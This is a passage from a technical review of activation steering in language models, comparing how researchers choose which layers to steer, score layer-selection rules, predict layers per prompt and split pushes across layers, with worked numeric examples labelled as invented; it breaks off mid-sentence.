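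The explanation for the early layers has only indirect support. *The Steerable Self* finds that the trait direction is already linearly organised at early-to-middle layers, at least in small Llama models. This suggests the direction forms fairly early, but doesn't show whether the very first layers have it.

Blas and colleagues' data show how misleading such evidence can be. They asked models whether a statement described them and recorded activations as the models answered "Yes" or "No". A simple classifier trained on these activations perfectly separated the trait from its opposite on new examples, at every layer of all 14 models. But the classifier only had to tell "Yes" from "No", so this result doesn't show that traits are present from the first layer. When the activations came from the statements themselves, the separation was perfect in only 0.6% of cases.

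The three layer sweeps are also hard to interpret as a test of this explanation because they added each vector at the layer it was read from. A poor result at layer 5 could therefore come from a poor vector or from a poor place to add it. To separate the two, researchers could read a vector at layer 20 and add it at layer 5, scaled to the same relative strength. If that worked well, the early layers would be a good place to steer, and the problem would lie in the vectors read there.

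The explanation for the late layers probably needs refining. Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned only the last three of Qwen2.5-14B's 48 layers on bad medical advice, and the model still learned to give it. My guess is that late steering fails because it adds the same vector at every token. Fine-tuned weights can respond differently to each context, but a fixed vector can't, and few layers remain to adapt its effect. None of these studies tested this directly.

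### Why sweeps disagree

One cause is the coarse grid of tested layers. *PERSONA* tested no layers between 15 and 20 or between 20 and 25, yet the score for "careless" rose from 15.6 at layer 15 to 84.4 at layer 20, then fell to 17.5 at layer 25. Layer 20 was the best of the five tested, but the peak could easily be at another of the 28 layers, such as 18 or 22.

The layer with the largest effect at one fixed strength may not have the largest effect when each layer is pushed to its limit. Blas and colleagues found that the trait score rose roughly linearly with strength, up to the strongest setting that kept the text fluent. A layer's maximum effect therefore depends on both how fast the score rises per unit of strength and how much strength the layer can take. Suppose one layer adds 0.3 points per unit and keeps the text fluent up to 5 units, while another adds 0.2 points per unit and keeps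 it fluent up to 10. At a strength of 2, the first layer adds 0.6 points and the second adds 0.4. At their limits, the first adds 1.5 points and the second adds 2.0.

The range of strengths tested can change whether steering beats prompting. Blas and colleagues found that steering with the best layer and strength for each trait beat an established personality-prompting method on the open-ended test in 11 of 14 models. An earlier study with a similar steering method had found that prompting worked better. Blas and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier study's narrower search and uncalibrated units of strength.

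The best layer may also depend on the kind of test. Blas and colleagues gave the questionnaire and the open-ended test to the same models with the same vectors. The open-ended scores peaked near the middle layers, but the questionnaire scores showed no clear pattern across layers. This may be because a single letter is easier to change than a whole answer, so steering at many different layers could change the letter without the model having to write anything that fits. A layer chosen on multiple-choice questions, as Panickssery and colleagues' was, may therefore not be the best one for free text.

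Results also depend on which tokens the vector comes from. Blas and colleagues compared six kinds of vector, including a difference in means taken from "Yes" or "No" answers and another from first-person statements expressing the trait. On the open-ended test, the statement vector had the strongest effect in 89.5% of comparisons and the yes-or-no vector in 1.2%. The gap was much smaller on the questionnaire, at 47.3% to 28.6%. A researcher sweeping layers with the yes-or-no vectors could easily have picked a different best layer, or concluded that no layer worked well.

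Even vectors for the same trait, read at the same layer, can point in quite different directions. Moskvoretskii and colleagues built three "evil" vectors for OLMo-3-7B, one each from character descriptions, dialogues and short stories. The cosine similarity between each pair was below 0.5 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions), but all three made the model's text more evil. Moskvoretskii and colleagues did not test whether the three vectors have the same best layer.

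Traits and models also differ in how well they respond to steering. Sheta, in *Not Neurotic Enough!*, a talk at the same ICML conference, reports that agreeableness and extraversion responded most reliably in small Llama models, while neuroticism was hard to steer in either direction. In *PERSONA*'s experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, however, the "nervous" vector at layer 20 raised the score from 13.0 to 45.6 at strength 1 and to 96.8 at strength 2. The discrepancy could come from the models themselves or from the vectors, layers and strengths used.

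Finally, a trait score may not measure what the operator cares about. *Persona Vectors in Games* steered Qwen2.5-7B for forgiveness and had it play economic games with a partner who had wronged it. As the steering strength rose, the judge rated the model's answers as more forgiving, but in several games its choices became less forgiving. In one game, it talked about carefully rebuilding trust while sending its partner less money. A layer sweep scored only by a judge could therefore favour a layer that changes how the model talks more than how it acts.

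### The highest trait score versus the best layer

A sweep that ignores coherence can favour a layer where the text is already becoming incoherent. The table below uses invented numbers for a 28-layer model steered at one of three layers. Each cell gives the trait score, then the coherence score.

| Layer | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35, 93 | 52, 86 | 60, 74 |
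| 14 | 48, 90 | 66, 82 | 74, 65 |
| 20 | 55, 84 | 83, 61 | 70, 30 |

The best layer depends on the minimum coherence required, because the trait-coherence frontiers of layers 10, 14 and 20 cross. Layer 20 has the highest trait score, 83, but its coherence at that setting is only 61. It also has the highest trait score if the operator tries only strength 1. If coherence must be at least 80, layer 14 is best, with a trait score of 66 compared with 55 for layer 20. If coherence must be at least 85, layer 10 is best, with a trait score of 52, and layer 20 has no acceptable setting.

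The published sweeps set very different limits on incoherence. Mukherjee and colleagues excluded a setting only if at least 25% of its answers were incoherent or severely repetitive, so a setting that produced gibberish in one answer out of five would still count. Blas and colleagues were stricter about fluency, but their classifier judged only whether the text was acceptable English, not whether the answer made sense or addressed the question. Their answers were also at most 64 tokens long, which gives errors little room to build up. In Moskvoretskii and colleagues' tests of the "evil" vectors on OLMo-3-7B, average coherence was between 52 and 78 out of 100, depending on the vector and the type of prompt. Some of the incoherence is probably due to the model itself, which had no training as an assistant.

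*PERSONA* gives no coherence scores for its sweep, so its layer 20 could resemble either layer 14 or layer 20 in the invented table. It does report that MMLU accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B was 0.70 with steering and 0.71 without. But that test used a version of the method that automatically sets the strengths for each prompt, and on MMLU it set them close to zero. The stable accuracy is therefore almost no evidence about the damage at strength 1.0. A nominal strength of 1 isn't necessarily mild, as Izawa and colleagues' humour example on the same model showed.

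## Can a good layer be found without trying them all, and does it depend on the prompt?

A fair layer sweep takes a lot of compute because it needs judged answers at every layer and several strengths. Several groups have proposed rules that use less compute by predicting the best layer from the activations that went into the steering vector, which the model computes at every layer anyway. On tests with Yes-or-No answers, the better rules beat a randomly chosen middle layer by one to three percentage points on average. The best layer also varies from prompt to prompt, and a trained predictor can exploit some of that variation. There is much less evidence on whether steering at layers chosen in these ways does less damage.

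### Rules that score a layer from the extraction data

The simplest rules train a classifier at each layer to tell activations that show the trait from those that don't. *A Causal Explainable Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) ranks layers by the classifier's accuracy and steers at the top few, which tend to be middle layers. In-Distribution Steering accepts a layer only if its classifier's F1 score is at least 0.7. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the classifier's positive labels that are correct) and recall (the share of actual positives it finds).

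Such classifiers can be accurate at too many layers to help narrow the choice. In Blas and colleagues' test on "Yes" and "No" answers, the classifier was perfect at every layer, so a threshold of 0.7 would have excluded none.

*Selective Steering* (2026) uses a stricter test. At each layer, it projects the average activation of each group onto the steering direction, and it steers only where the two results have opposite signs. For example, it would steer at a layer with results of 2 and −2 but not at one with 9 and 5. The test is only meaningful on uncentred activations, because centring two groups of equal size always puts their averages on opposite sides of zero. Most layers that pass are in the middle of the model or later. The method targets harmful behaviour, so its results may not carry over to traits.

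Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LayerNavigator*, add two scores together. The first, discriminability, measures how well the two groups separate along the steering vector:

D = B / (B + W)

B is the scatter between the groups, which grows as their averages move apart. W is the scatter within the groups, which grows as examples lie farther from their own group's average. The second score, consistency (C), is the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the steering vector. The chosen layer is the one with the highest D + C.

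*TOPOSTEER* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) uses only the difference within each pair, not the two groups themselves. It treats each difference as a point and connects all the points with straight lines of the smallest possible total length, forming a minimum spanning tree. The length of this tree is the layer's score, and the method picks the layer with the longest tree.

### A worked example

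The table shows two invented layers with three example pairs each and activations of only two entries.

| Layer | Pair | Shows the trait | Does not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | (3, 3) | (−1, 3) | (4, 0) |
| A | 2 | (2, −1) | (−2, −2) | (4, 1) |
| A | 3 | (1, −2) | (−3, −1) | (4, −1) |
| B | 1 | (4, 3) | (−1, −1) | (5, 4) |
| B | 2 | (0, −1) | (1, 3) | (−1, −4) |
| B | 3 | (−1, −2) | (−3, −2) | (2, 0) |

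Both rules first standardise each entry to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Here every entry already averages 0 and has the same spread in both layers, so standardising would shrink all the numbers equally and leave the rankings unchanged.

In layer A, the steering vector is the average difference, (4, 0), so only the first entry matters for discriminability. The group averages of that entry are 2 and −2, so B = 6 × 2² = 24 for the six activations. The total scatter, B + W, is the sum of the squared first entries, or 28, so D = 24/28 = 0.86. The three differences point in almost the same direction, so C is 0.98. LayerNavigator's score is 0.86 + 0.98 = 1.84. The tree joins (4, 0) to (4, 1) and to (4, −1), with a length of 1 + 1 = 2.

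In layer B, the steering vector is (2, 0) and the group averages are 1 and −1, so B = 6 and D = 6/28 = 0.21. Because pair 2 points backwards, C falls to 0.51 and the total to 0.73. The shortest tree joins (2, 0) to each of the other two points with a line of length 5, so the tree's length is 10.

LayerNavigator picks layer A and TopoSteer picks layer B. Nguyen and colleagues prove that this conflict is systematic. Spreading out the individual examples while the group averages stay fixed always lowers discriminability and lengthens the tree.

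The case for preferring long trees is empirical. Nguyen and colleagues don't prove that a longer tree makes steering work better, and it is not obvious why it should. One vector represents the pairs in layer A very well and those in layer B badly. They also warn that a tree can be long because the pairs fall into two separate clusters. The average difference then points into the gap between the clusters and represents neither. Their method reports the share of the tree's length that lies in its longest line, so an operator can spot such layers.

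### How well the rules choose

Nguyen and colleagues tested the rules on five Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They used six tasks from a set of persona questions written by Anthropic: conscientiousness, following a religion, self-awareness, self-improvement, building alliances and maximising impact. They used about 700 pairs per task to compute the vectors and score the layers, and 100 other questions for testing. They measured the probability that the model gave to the answer matching the trait. All the methods used the same vectors at strength 1 and differed only in the layer.

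The table shows the results of steering one layer, as percentages averaged over the six tasks. "Random" is a layer picked at random from the middle third of the model.

| Model | Unsteered | Random | Discriminability alone | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer | TopoSteer, unit length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 66.7 | 70.5 | 72.8 | 73.8 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| Llama-8B | 77.6 | 80.0 | 79.7 | 81.3 | 83.4 | 82.7 |
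| Qwen-3B | 64.3 | 63.9 | 61.1 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 71.8 |
| Qwen-7B | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.9 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 85.7 |
| Qwen-32B | 82.7 | 83.1 | 82.8 | 83.4 | 83.2 | 83.2 |

The last column shows a variant that rescales every pair's difference to length 1 before building the tree, so that only directions count. Nguyen and colleagues also steered two and three layers at once, for 15 comparisons with LayerNavigator in all. The 10 wins, one tie and four losses they report for TopoSteer are from this unit-length variant. The version they describe as their main method won seven, tied one and lost seven.

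The gains are also uneven. On Qwen-3B, the unit-length variant gained 7.5 points over the unsteered model, while LayerNavigator gained almost nothing. On Qwen-7B, no rule gained a full point, perhaps partly because the model already gave the trait-matching answer a probability of 85% without steering. But a high starting point can't fully explain the weak results in large models, because Qwen-32B started at only 61% on the religion task and the best rule raised it to just 63%. With 100 test questions per task, differences of a few tenths of a point between rules mean very little.

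The big gain on Qwen-3B unexpectedly came from steering at layer 35, the last of the model's 36 layers. The unit-length variant chose that layer for all six tasks, while LayerNavigator chose layers 21 to 25. Steering at the last layer did poorly in the sweeps of free-form answers. The gain here may be because a vector added at the last layer acts almost directly on the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", which are all that this test measures. If the model leans towards "Yes" whatever the question, a fixed push towards "No" would raise its average score without making it any more conscientious. The raw vector may also be longer at the last layer, which would make strength 1 a bigger push there than in the middle layers. An operator who wants a conscientious essay has reason to be cautious about this result.

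Nguyen and colleagues also searched a much larger family of tree-like scores and picked the best one for each model and task after seeing the test results. These scores matched or beat LayerNavigator in 29 of 30 cases, by 4 points on average. Because they were picked this way, the result shows only that better layers exist. No single score was best for every model and task.

The evidence on discriminability conflicts. In the table, discriminability alone did slightly worse on average than a random middle layer. But Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Predictable Steering*, a paper at the 2026 ICML conference, report that the discriminability index d′ reliably identifies the best steering layer. By its usual definition, d′ is the distance between the two group averages along the steering vector, divided by the standard deviation within the groups. For two groups of equal size:

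D = d′² / (d′² + 4)

In layer A of the worked example, d′² is 24, which gives D = 24/28 as before. D rises whenever d′ does, so both measures rank layers in the same order if they use the same activations. The disagreement must come from something else, such as the models, the behaviours, the standardising step or how each group measured success.

### Does the best layer change with the prompt?

All the rules so far give one layer per trait. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) argue in *Where to Steer* that the right layer also depends on the prompt. They first prove this is possible, using a tiny model with four tokens and three layers. Layer 1 looks up a two-entry vector for the token, layer 2 replaces negative entries with zero, and layer 3 scores the possible next tokens. A formula then turns those scores into a rating of the target behaviour.

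One token has the vector (1, −32) and a rating of 1 without steering. The steering vector for layer 1 is (1, −6), and adding it gives (2, −38). Layer 2 then sets the second entry to zero, giving (2, 0), so only the helpful change to the first entry remains and the rating rises to 3. The steering vector for layer 2 is (1, 4). Adding it after the zeroing step gives (2, 4), and the second entry lowers the rating to 0.

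Another token has the vector (1, 16), also with a rating of 1. Its second entry is positive, so layer 2 doesn't change it. Steering at layer 1 lowers the rating to 0, and steering at layer 2 raises it to 6. So the two tokens have different best layers, and for each, steering at the other layer is worse than not steering.

The proof depends on a deliberately non-linear rating formula. With a linear one, layer 2 would always be best. Gadgil and colleagues argue, plausibly, that real behaviours are non-linear too, but the example can't show how often the best layer varies in real models or by how much.

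For that, they steered Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat on 13 behaviours, including openness, narcissism and willingness to accept a change of goals. For each two-choice question, they took the log-probability of the trait-matching answer minus that of the other answer, at seven steering strengths α from −1.5 to 1.5. Their measure, steerability, is the slope of the line that best fits these differences against α. If the difference is −1 at α = −1, 0.2 at α = 0 and 1.4 at α = 1, the steerability is 1.2. A negative slope means steering pushes the answer the wrong way.

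The best fixed layer for most behaviours was 11 or 13 of 32 in the Llama model and 21 or 31 of 40 in the Qwen model. The best layer for an individual question was on average 3.8 layers away from the fixed one in Llama and 6.5 in Qwen. Picking the best layer for each question raised average steerability by 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen. These gains are upper limits, since they come from trying every layer on each question and keeping the best one.

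A usable method has to predict the layer before steering. Gadgil and colleagues split each behaviour's 1,000 questions, using 40% for training, 10% for validation and 50% for testing. The method has four steps:

1. Steer every training question at every layer and record the layer with the highest steerability.
2. Convert each question into a vector with a text-embedding model from OpenAI.
3. Train a small neural network to predict the best layer from that vector.
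4. For a new question, steer at the layer that the network predicts.

The table compares this with the best fixed layer, both for an ordinary difference in means and for Learn to Steer, which uses a small network to produce a separate steering vector for each prompt.

| Model | Vector | Steerability, fixed layer | Steerability, predicted layer | Share steered the right way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
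| Llama-2-7B-Chat | difference in means | 1.26 | 1.50 | 75% → 85% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Learn to Steer | 2.10 | 2.36 | 90% → 92% |
| Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat | difference in means | 1.49 | 1.68 | 83% → 85% |
| Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat | Learn to Steer | 1.89 | 2.07 | 88% → 92% |

With difference-in-means vectors, the predictor raised steerability by 19% in Llama and 12% in Qwen, well short of the upper limits. On two other data sets, it found the best layer only 40 to 45% of the time. It still helps because a question's second- and third-best layers also beat the fixed layer on average, though the fourth-best doesn't. In Llama, changing the vector mattered more than changing the layer. Learn to Steer at a fixed layer scored 2.10, compared with 1.50 for difference in means at a predicted layer.

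Gadgil and colleagues then tested the predictor, without retraining it, on prompts with an added sentence that either encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, such as a statement that the model subscribes to deontology. The sentence went in either the system prompt or the user's message. With the difference in means, the predicted layer still beat the fixed one in all eight combinations of model and added sentence, by 12 to 47%. In a few cases, such as narcissism in the Qwen model, the fixed layer had pushed the average answer the wrong way, and the predicted layers reversed this. The change to the prompts was mild, however, because the behaviours and the question format stayed the same. Each behaviour has its own predictor, so steering a new trait requires training a new one.

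The method also needs the sweep, because its training labels come from steering at every layer on every training question. Gadgil and colleagues point out that choosing a good fixed layer takes the same sweep, so the method adds little time, with under a second of training for each behaviour with the difference in means and under a second per prompt. But TopoSteer and LayerNavigator need no steered answers. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (Nelwan and Wicaksono, 2026) extends the idea to choosing several layers for each prompt.

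In a later test on Qwen3-32B, which has 64 layers, the predictor raised steerability with the difference in means from 0.23 with a fixed layer to 0.99. The gain is large mainly because the fixed layer did so badly, steering only 52% of questions in the right direction. A single layer may suit fewer prompts in a deeper model, but results from one model are weak evidence for that.

### A fixed layer plus a prompt-chosen one

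*Activation-Space Personality Steering* combines the two approaches for the Big Five traits. It chooses each trait's fixed layer by testing every layer on short, neutral prompts with no trait words. At each layer, it adds a very small push in the trait direction and measures how much the next-token probabilities change, how far the new distribution diverges from the old one, and how often the most likely token changes. It then picks the layer with the highest weighted sum of these three measures.

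At run time, the method runs a simpler test on each new prompt to find the layer where steering changes the next-token scores most. It then steers at this layer with a weight of 0.2 and at the fixed layer with a weight of 0.8. It uses the same trait direction at every layer, computed by averaging over layers and projecting the result into a subspace shared by the five traits.

The paper's measure of control is the gap between a GPT model's ratings, from 1 to 5, of answers with a trait steered up and answers with it steered down. The table gives the average gap over the five traits.

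| Model | Both layers | Fixed layer only | Prompt-chosen layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2.64 | 1.47 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 2.80 | 2.06 | 1.60 |

The paper gives 1.8 for the last figure, but its five trait scores average 1.6. The prompt-chosen layer alone was unreliable. In the Llama model it moved neuroticism by only 0.2, compared with 1.75 for the fixed layer alone. Giving the prompt-chosen layer more than 30% of the weight reduced both control and general ability.

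Moving a fifth of the push to another layer nearly doubled the effect in the Llama model, a surprisingly large gain. The paper's explanation is that early changes to an answer grow as the model continues writing, so a small push at a sensitive layer can have a big effect. That may be right, but the comparison also changes the number of steered layers from one to two. The paper doesn't test the same 0.8 and 0.2 split with a second layer chosen without regard to the prompt, which would show whether adapting to the prompt matters.

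The paper also measures MMLU and ARC-Challenge accuracy in three models while steering each trait in both directions. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| Model | Strength | MMLU, average | MMLU, worst | ARC, average | ARC, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4 | −0.9 | −2.2 | −2.2 | −6 |
| Ministral-8B | 6 | −2.0 | −5.4 | −3.9 | −9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6 | −1.0 | −3.9 | −2.6 | −6 |

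The paper concludes that steering preserves reasoning and knowledge. The average losses are small, but the 9-point drop from steering Ministral towards neuroticism is not. Some of that drop may be noise. The paper reports using 500 ARC questions, but all 33 ARC scores are whole percentages, which would be very unlikely with 500 questions. The real number was probably 100 or fewer, and scores often vary by several points in samples of that size.

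### Does a rule that finds strong control also find low damage?

None of these scoring rules includes a measure of damage, so to find out whether they avoid it anyway, researchers have to compare the damage at the layers each rule chooses. Of the papers above, *TOPOSTEER* reports the most direct comparison, using the perplexity of the text each steered model writes. In the two Llama models, steering one layer chosen by LayerNavigator or TopoSteer changed average perplexity by less than 1%, which is too little to separate the rules. The Qwen results are more informative. The table shows the gain in the probability of the trait-matching answer, in points, and the average perplexity over the six tasks.

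| Layer chosen by | Qwen-3B, gain | Qwen-3B, perplexity | Qwen-32B, gain | Qwen-32B, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no steering | – | 4.8 | – | 3.7 |
| random middle layer | −0.4 | 4.9 | +0.4 | 3.8 |
| LayerNavigator | 0.0 | 6.4 | +0.7 | 4.2 |
| TopoSteer | +0.6 | 5.7 | +0.6 | 4.1 |
| TopoSteer, unit length | +7.5 | 5.6 | +0.5 | 4.2 |

In Qwen-3B, the rule with by far the strongest control also raised perplexity less than LayerNavigator did. In Qwen-32B, every rule gained about as much control as a random middle layer but raised perplexity several times as much. So strong control doesn't reliably come with either low or high damage. Izawa and colleagues found that perplexity is a weak test of damage.

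Nguyen and colleagues also measured MMLU, but only while steering conscientiousness. With one steered layer, accuracy changed by about half a point or less under every rule they compared. This is only mildly reassuring, because MMLU misses a lot of the damage steering can do.

Gadgil and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to rate answers to open-ended questions about truthfulness and safety for fluency, repetition and coherence, each from 1 to 5. Every average was above 4.5, whether the model was unsteered, steered at a fixed layer or steered at a predicted layer. The steering strength was 1, so these ratings don't show which way of choosing the layer would better preserve quality at higher strengths.

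*Selective Steering* reports that its layer choice preserves coherence and general abilities. It attributes the collapse of earlier rotation-based steering in models with fewer than 7 billion parameters to steering every layer in the same way. But its method also rotates each activation, which keeps the activation's length unchanged, instead of adding a vector, so the layer choice may explain only part of these results.

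The rule in *Activation-Space Personality Steering* could favour damaging layers, because it picks the layer where a small push most disturbs the model's predictions on neutral prompts. Raj used almost the same quantity to measure general disturbance. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* limits the harm by choosing the strongest push that keeps average fluency at 3.5 out of 5 or higher. It reports MMLU and ARC results only for the two-layer version, so we can't tell from them whether the fixed layer alone would have done less damage.

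## Is it better to steer one layer or to divide the push among several?

Steering several layers at full strength usually strengthens a trait more than steering one. But much of the gain comes from the larger total push, which an operator could also get by raising α at a single layer. Two experiments that kept the total push about equal favoured dividing it among several layers, but neither is conclusive. *PERSONA* argues that one well-chosen layer is enough, but its sweep never steered more than one layer at a time, so it can't show whether several would do better.

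### How the pushes add up

A vector added at one layer stays in the residual stream, so an operator who also steers the next layers adds to a push that is already there. Suppose the operator adds v₁, v₂ and v₃ at layers 14, 15 and 16 with α = 1. Above layer 16, the stream contains v₁ + v₂ + v₃. For K vectors of length 1, where every pair has cosine similarity c, the length of the sum is:

√(K + K(K − 1)c)

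In *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, Nelwan and Wicaksono measured an average cosine of 0.65 between steering vectors from the middle layers of Llama-3-8B. With K = 3 and c = 0.65, the sum of the unit vectors has length √(3 + 3.9) = 2.63, so three additions at full strength push 2.63 times as hard as one. The table shows the total push for two common ways of scaling each addition down.

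| Steered layers | Full strength | Each scaled by 1/√K | Each scaled by 1/K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.82 | 1.28 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 2.63 | 1.52 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 4.24 | 1.90 | 0.85 |

The scaling factor that keeps the total length at 1 is 1/√K if the vectors are perpendicular and 1/K if they are identical. For three vectors with pairwise cosines of 0.65, it is 1/2.63, or 0.38.

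When a paper steers several layers, the total push can be much stronger than its α suggests. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026), a study of sycophancy, adds the same length-1 vector at layers 19, 20 and 21, so the total push is exactly 3α. *Persona Non Grata* steers layers 8 to 15 of Llama-3.1-8B with α = 1 at each. If those eight vectors had length 1 and pairwise cosines of 0.65, their sum would have a length of 6.7. For larger models, the paper still steers eight layers but spaces them out, for instance between layers 20 and 45 of Gemma-3-27B. Vectors from distant layers probably align less, so the same α would give a different total.

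This arithmetic leaves out the layers in between, which read the altered stream and change their own output. Zhao (2026), in *Depth-Aware Activation Steering via Attention Residuals*, added a vector for concise speech at layer 12 of Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has 24 layers. The cosine between the vector and the resulting change in the stream was 0.62 at layer 12, 0.42 at layer 17 and 0.18 at layer 23. By layer 23, other changes had largely cancelled the original push or become larger than it. The arithmetic also assumes vectors of equal length, which raw differences in means rarely have.

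According to *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026), when several traits are steered together, the shift from one vector distorts the activations that later vectors act on, and the text degrades. Giving each trait its own layer may or may not help. *SYNC* cites earlier work in which separate layers reduced interference, but *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports that vectors on different layers amplified each other and harmed coherence.

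### Adding only the difference at each layer

Instead of scaling the vectors down, an operator can add the full vector at the lowest steered layer and only the change at each layer above it:

d₁ = v₁

dₖ = vₖ − vₖ₋₁

The sum d₁ + d₂ + d₃ is v₁ + (v₂ − v₁) + (v₃ − v₂), which equals v₃. At every steered layer, the accumulated push equals that layer's own vector.

Suppose the three vectors are (2, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 1). Adding all of them in full gives (7, 2), which has length 7.3. The increments are (2, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), which sum to (3, 1), with length 3.2. In the example with three length-1 vectors and cosines of 0.65, each later increment has length 0.84, but the total stays at 1 because the increments mainly change the push's direction rather than its length.

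The increment from one layer to the next is the average difference between what that layer's attention and MLP write when the model shows the trait and what they write when it doesn't. Izawa and colleagues found that persona vectors in the residual stream change direction sharply at one layer and then stay stable up to the top layer. Most of the change in direction would therefore happen around that layer.

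The scheme is only arithmetic, and it has a weakness. A layer that reads the steered stream may already write part of the trait difference by itself, and the increment would then add that part a second time. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, describe a sequential method that avoids this:

1. Compute the difference in means at the lowest steered layer.
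2. Run the examples that lack the trait through the model again, with that push applied.
3. At the next layer, measure the gap that remains between these steered examples and the ones that show the trait, and add that gap as the next vector.
4. Repeat for each layer above.

If a layer has already responded fully to the earlier push, the remaining gap is close to zero and the operator adds almost nothing. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues proved that this method can still leave a persistent gap, so they added terms for the gaps at earlier layers and for how fast the gap is changing. Their experiments cover toxicity, jailbreaking and image style, not traits such as warmth, so they provide only indirect evidence about trait steering.

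Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, make a similar correction while the model generates text. They steer every layer that passes their F1 test. At each layer and token, they choose the largest strength that keeps the activation within the range of 95% of the examples showing the behaviour. That activation already includes the earlier pushes, so a layer receives a smaller push if the lower layers have moved the activation far enough.

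Vogels and colleagues tested this on free-form answers from six models of 1 to 9 billion parameters, for hallucination, short-sighted reward seeking and refusal. Among answers that lacked the target behaviour, the score is the share that steering corrected, and it is negative if steering does net harm. On average, their method scored 0.55, compared with 0.32 for a fixed strength of 1, while perplexity rose from 4.3 to 4.7. A rival method scored 0.18 with a perplexity of 7.7. Its strengths stayed large through successive layers in an example that collapsed, and the researchers blame the cumulative effect of strong pushes across layers and tokens.

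### A search for the best three layers

Nelwan and Wicaksono ran the most thorough test of layer combinations. They steered Llama-3-8B and Cohere's Aya-Expanse-8B, both with 32 layers, on six traits: conscientiousness, following Christianity, claiming consciousness, wanting allies, wanting impact on the world and wanting greater intelligence. Each test question asked for a Yes or No, and they measured the probability of the answer that matched the trait. They steered up to five layers at once, always at the last token at every step. With K layers steered, they made each addition either at full strength or scaled by 1/√K.

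Trying all 4,960 possible sets of three layers on each test prompt and keeping the best one worked only slightly better than taking the three layers with the largest individual effects on that prompt. The average gain from the full search was no more than about 2.6 percentage points for any trait and model.

Nelwan and Wicaksono's explanation is that the useful layers are nearly interchangeable. Vectors from layers 13 to 19 had an average cosine similarity of 0.65 in Llama and 0.61 in Aya, and the closest neighbours reached 0.92 and 0.85. Pairs of layers had a synergy of only a few thousandths in probability, about a hundredth of a single layer's effect. They conclude that the vectors don't stack. If synergy means the effect beyond the sum of the two separate effects, as it usually does, a value near zero would also fit effects that add up. Either way, no pair had a special combined effect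 that testing the layers singly would miss.

The next table gives Llama's average probability of the trait-matching answer over the six traits, with every addition at full strength. "Best fixed set" uses the same layers for every prompt, while "prompt's own top layers" chooses them for each prompt. Both choices rely on knowing the correct answers. "Predicted layers" extends single-layer prediction by ranking several layers from the prompt alone.

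| Steered layers | LayerNavigator's set | Best fixed set | Prompt's own top layers | Predicted layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78 | 78 | 78 | 78 |
| 1 | 81 | 85 | 87 | 87 |
| 2 | 85 | 86 | 93 | 92 |
| 3 | 86 | 82 | 95 | 94 |

When the layers were chosen to suit each prompt, each extra layer helped, though by less each time. With the best fixed set of layers, adding a third made the results worse, and with five the average had fallen to 67, well below the unsteered model's. The effects were smaller in Aya, where steering each prompt's top layers raised the average from 87 to 89, 90 and 91.

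Fixed sets fail because they push every prompt the same way. On each Llama trait where the best fixed set hurt prompts whose correct answer was No, it helped those whose answer was Yes by roughly 10 to 19 points. Choosing layers for each prompt mostly avoids this. Nelwan and Wicaksono tested how much of the benefit was specific to the prompt by steering with layers chosen for a different prompt. For the trait of wanting impact in Llama, steering with a prompt's own layers gained 33 points. Using layers from another prompt with the same correct answer gained 30, and using layers from one with the opposite answer gained only 13. So most of the advantage there came from pushing towards the right word, Yes or No. The benefit may be much smaller for free-form answers, which don't have a single right word.

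### Extra layers or extra push?

In the same search, a third layer helped much more when it was a middle layer. On prompts where the unsteered model had room to improve, the best three-layer set included one of the bottom three layers, where steering has almost no effect, 33% of the time in Llama and 61% in Aya. In those cases, the third layer added at most 0.15 points. When the third layer was a middle layer, it added 8.0 points in Llama and 7.3 in Aya.

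Those 8 points came from steering each layer at full strength, so the total push grew with the number of layers. The comparison below uses the same kind of Llama prompts. The one-layer figure is an estimate from the full-test averages, assuming that prompts already above 99% barely moved.

| Best layers for each prompt | Total push, by the arithmetic above | Gain in probability |
|---|---|---|
| One layer at full strength | 1.00 | about 18 points |
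| Three layers, each scaled by 1/√3 | 1.52 | 24 points |
| Three layers at full strength | 2.63 | 33 points |

The gain rises with the total push, as it would if the number of layers didn't matter. Nelwan and Wicaksono never steered one layer at α = 1.5 or 2.6, the comparison that would show whether the extra layers themselves have an effect. I would not count their results as evidence that three layers beat one at an equal push.

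### Fluency and the rule for stopping

To measure fluency, Nelwan and Wicaksono had the steered model explain its answer in 200 tokens and computed the perplexity of the explanation with GPT-2-medium. They counted a severe failure whenever steering raised perplexity by more than 100. Of the 942 failures, 915 (97%) came from Llama steered towards wanting allies. Of those 915, 30 came from steering three layers, 261 from four and 624 from five. There are only 100 test prompts for this model and trait, so the counts include the same prompts steered with many different sets of layers.

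All 942 failures happened at full strength rather than with the 1/√K scaling. When the best fixed set of five layers steered Llama towards wanting allies, average perplexity rose by 810 at full strength and by 9 with scaling. This is strong evidence that the total push, not the number of layers, caused the collapse. The residual stream didn't get longer in the collapsed cases, and Nelwan and Wicaksono conclude that the steering direction crowds out the other information in it.

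Their remedy is a gate that adds layers one at a time and stops when another layer isn't worth it:

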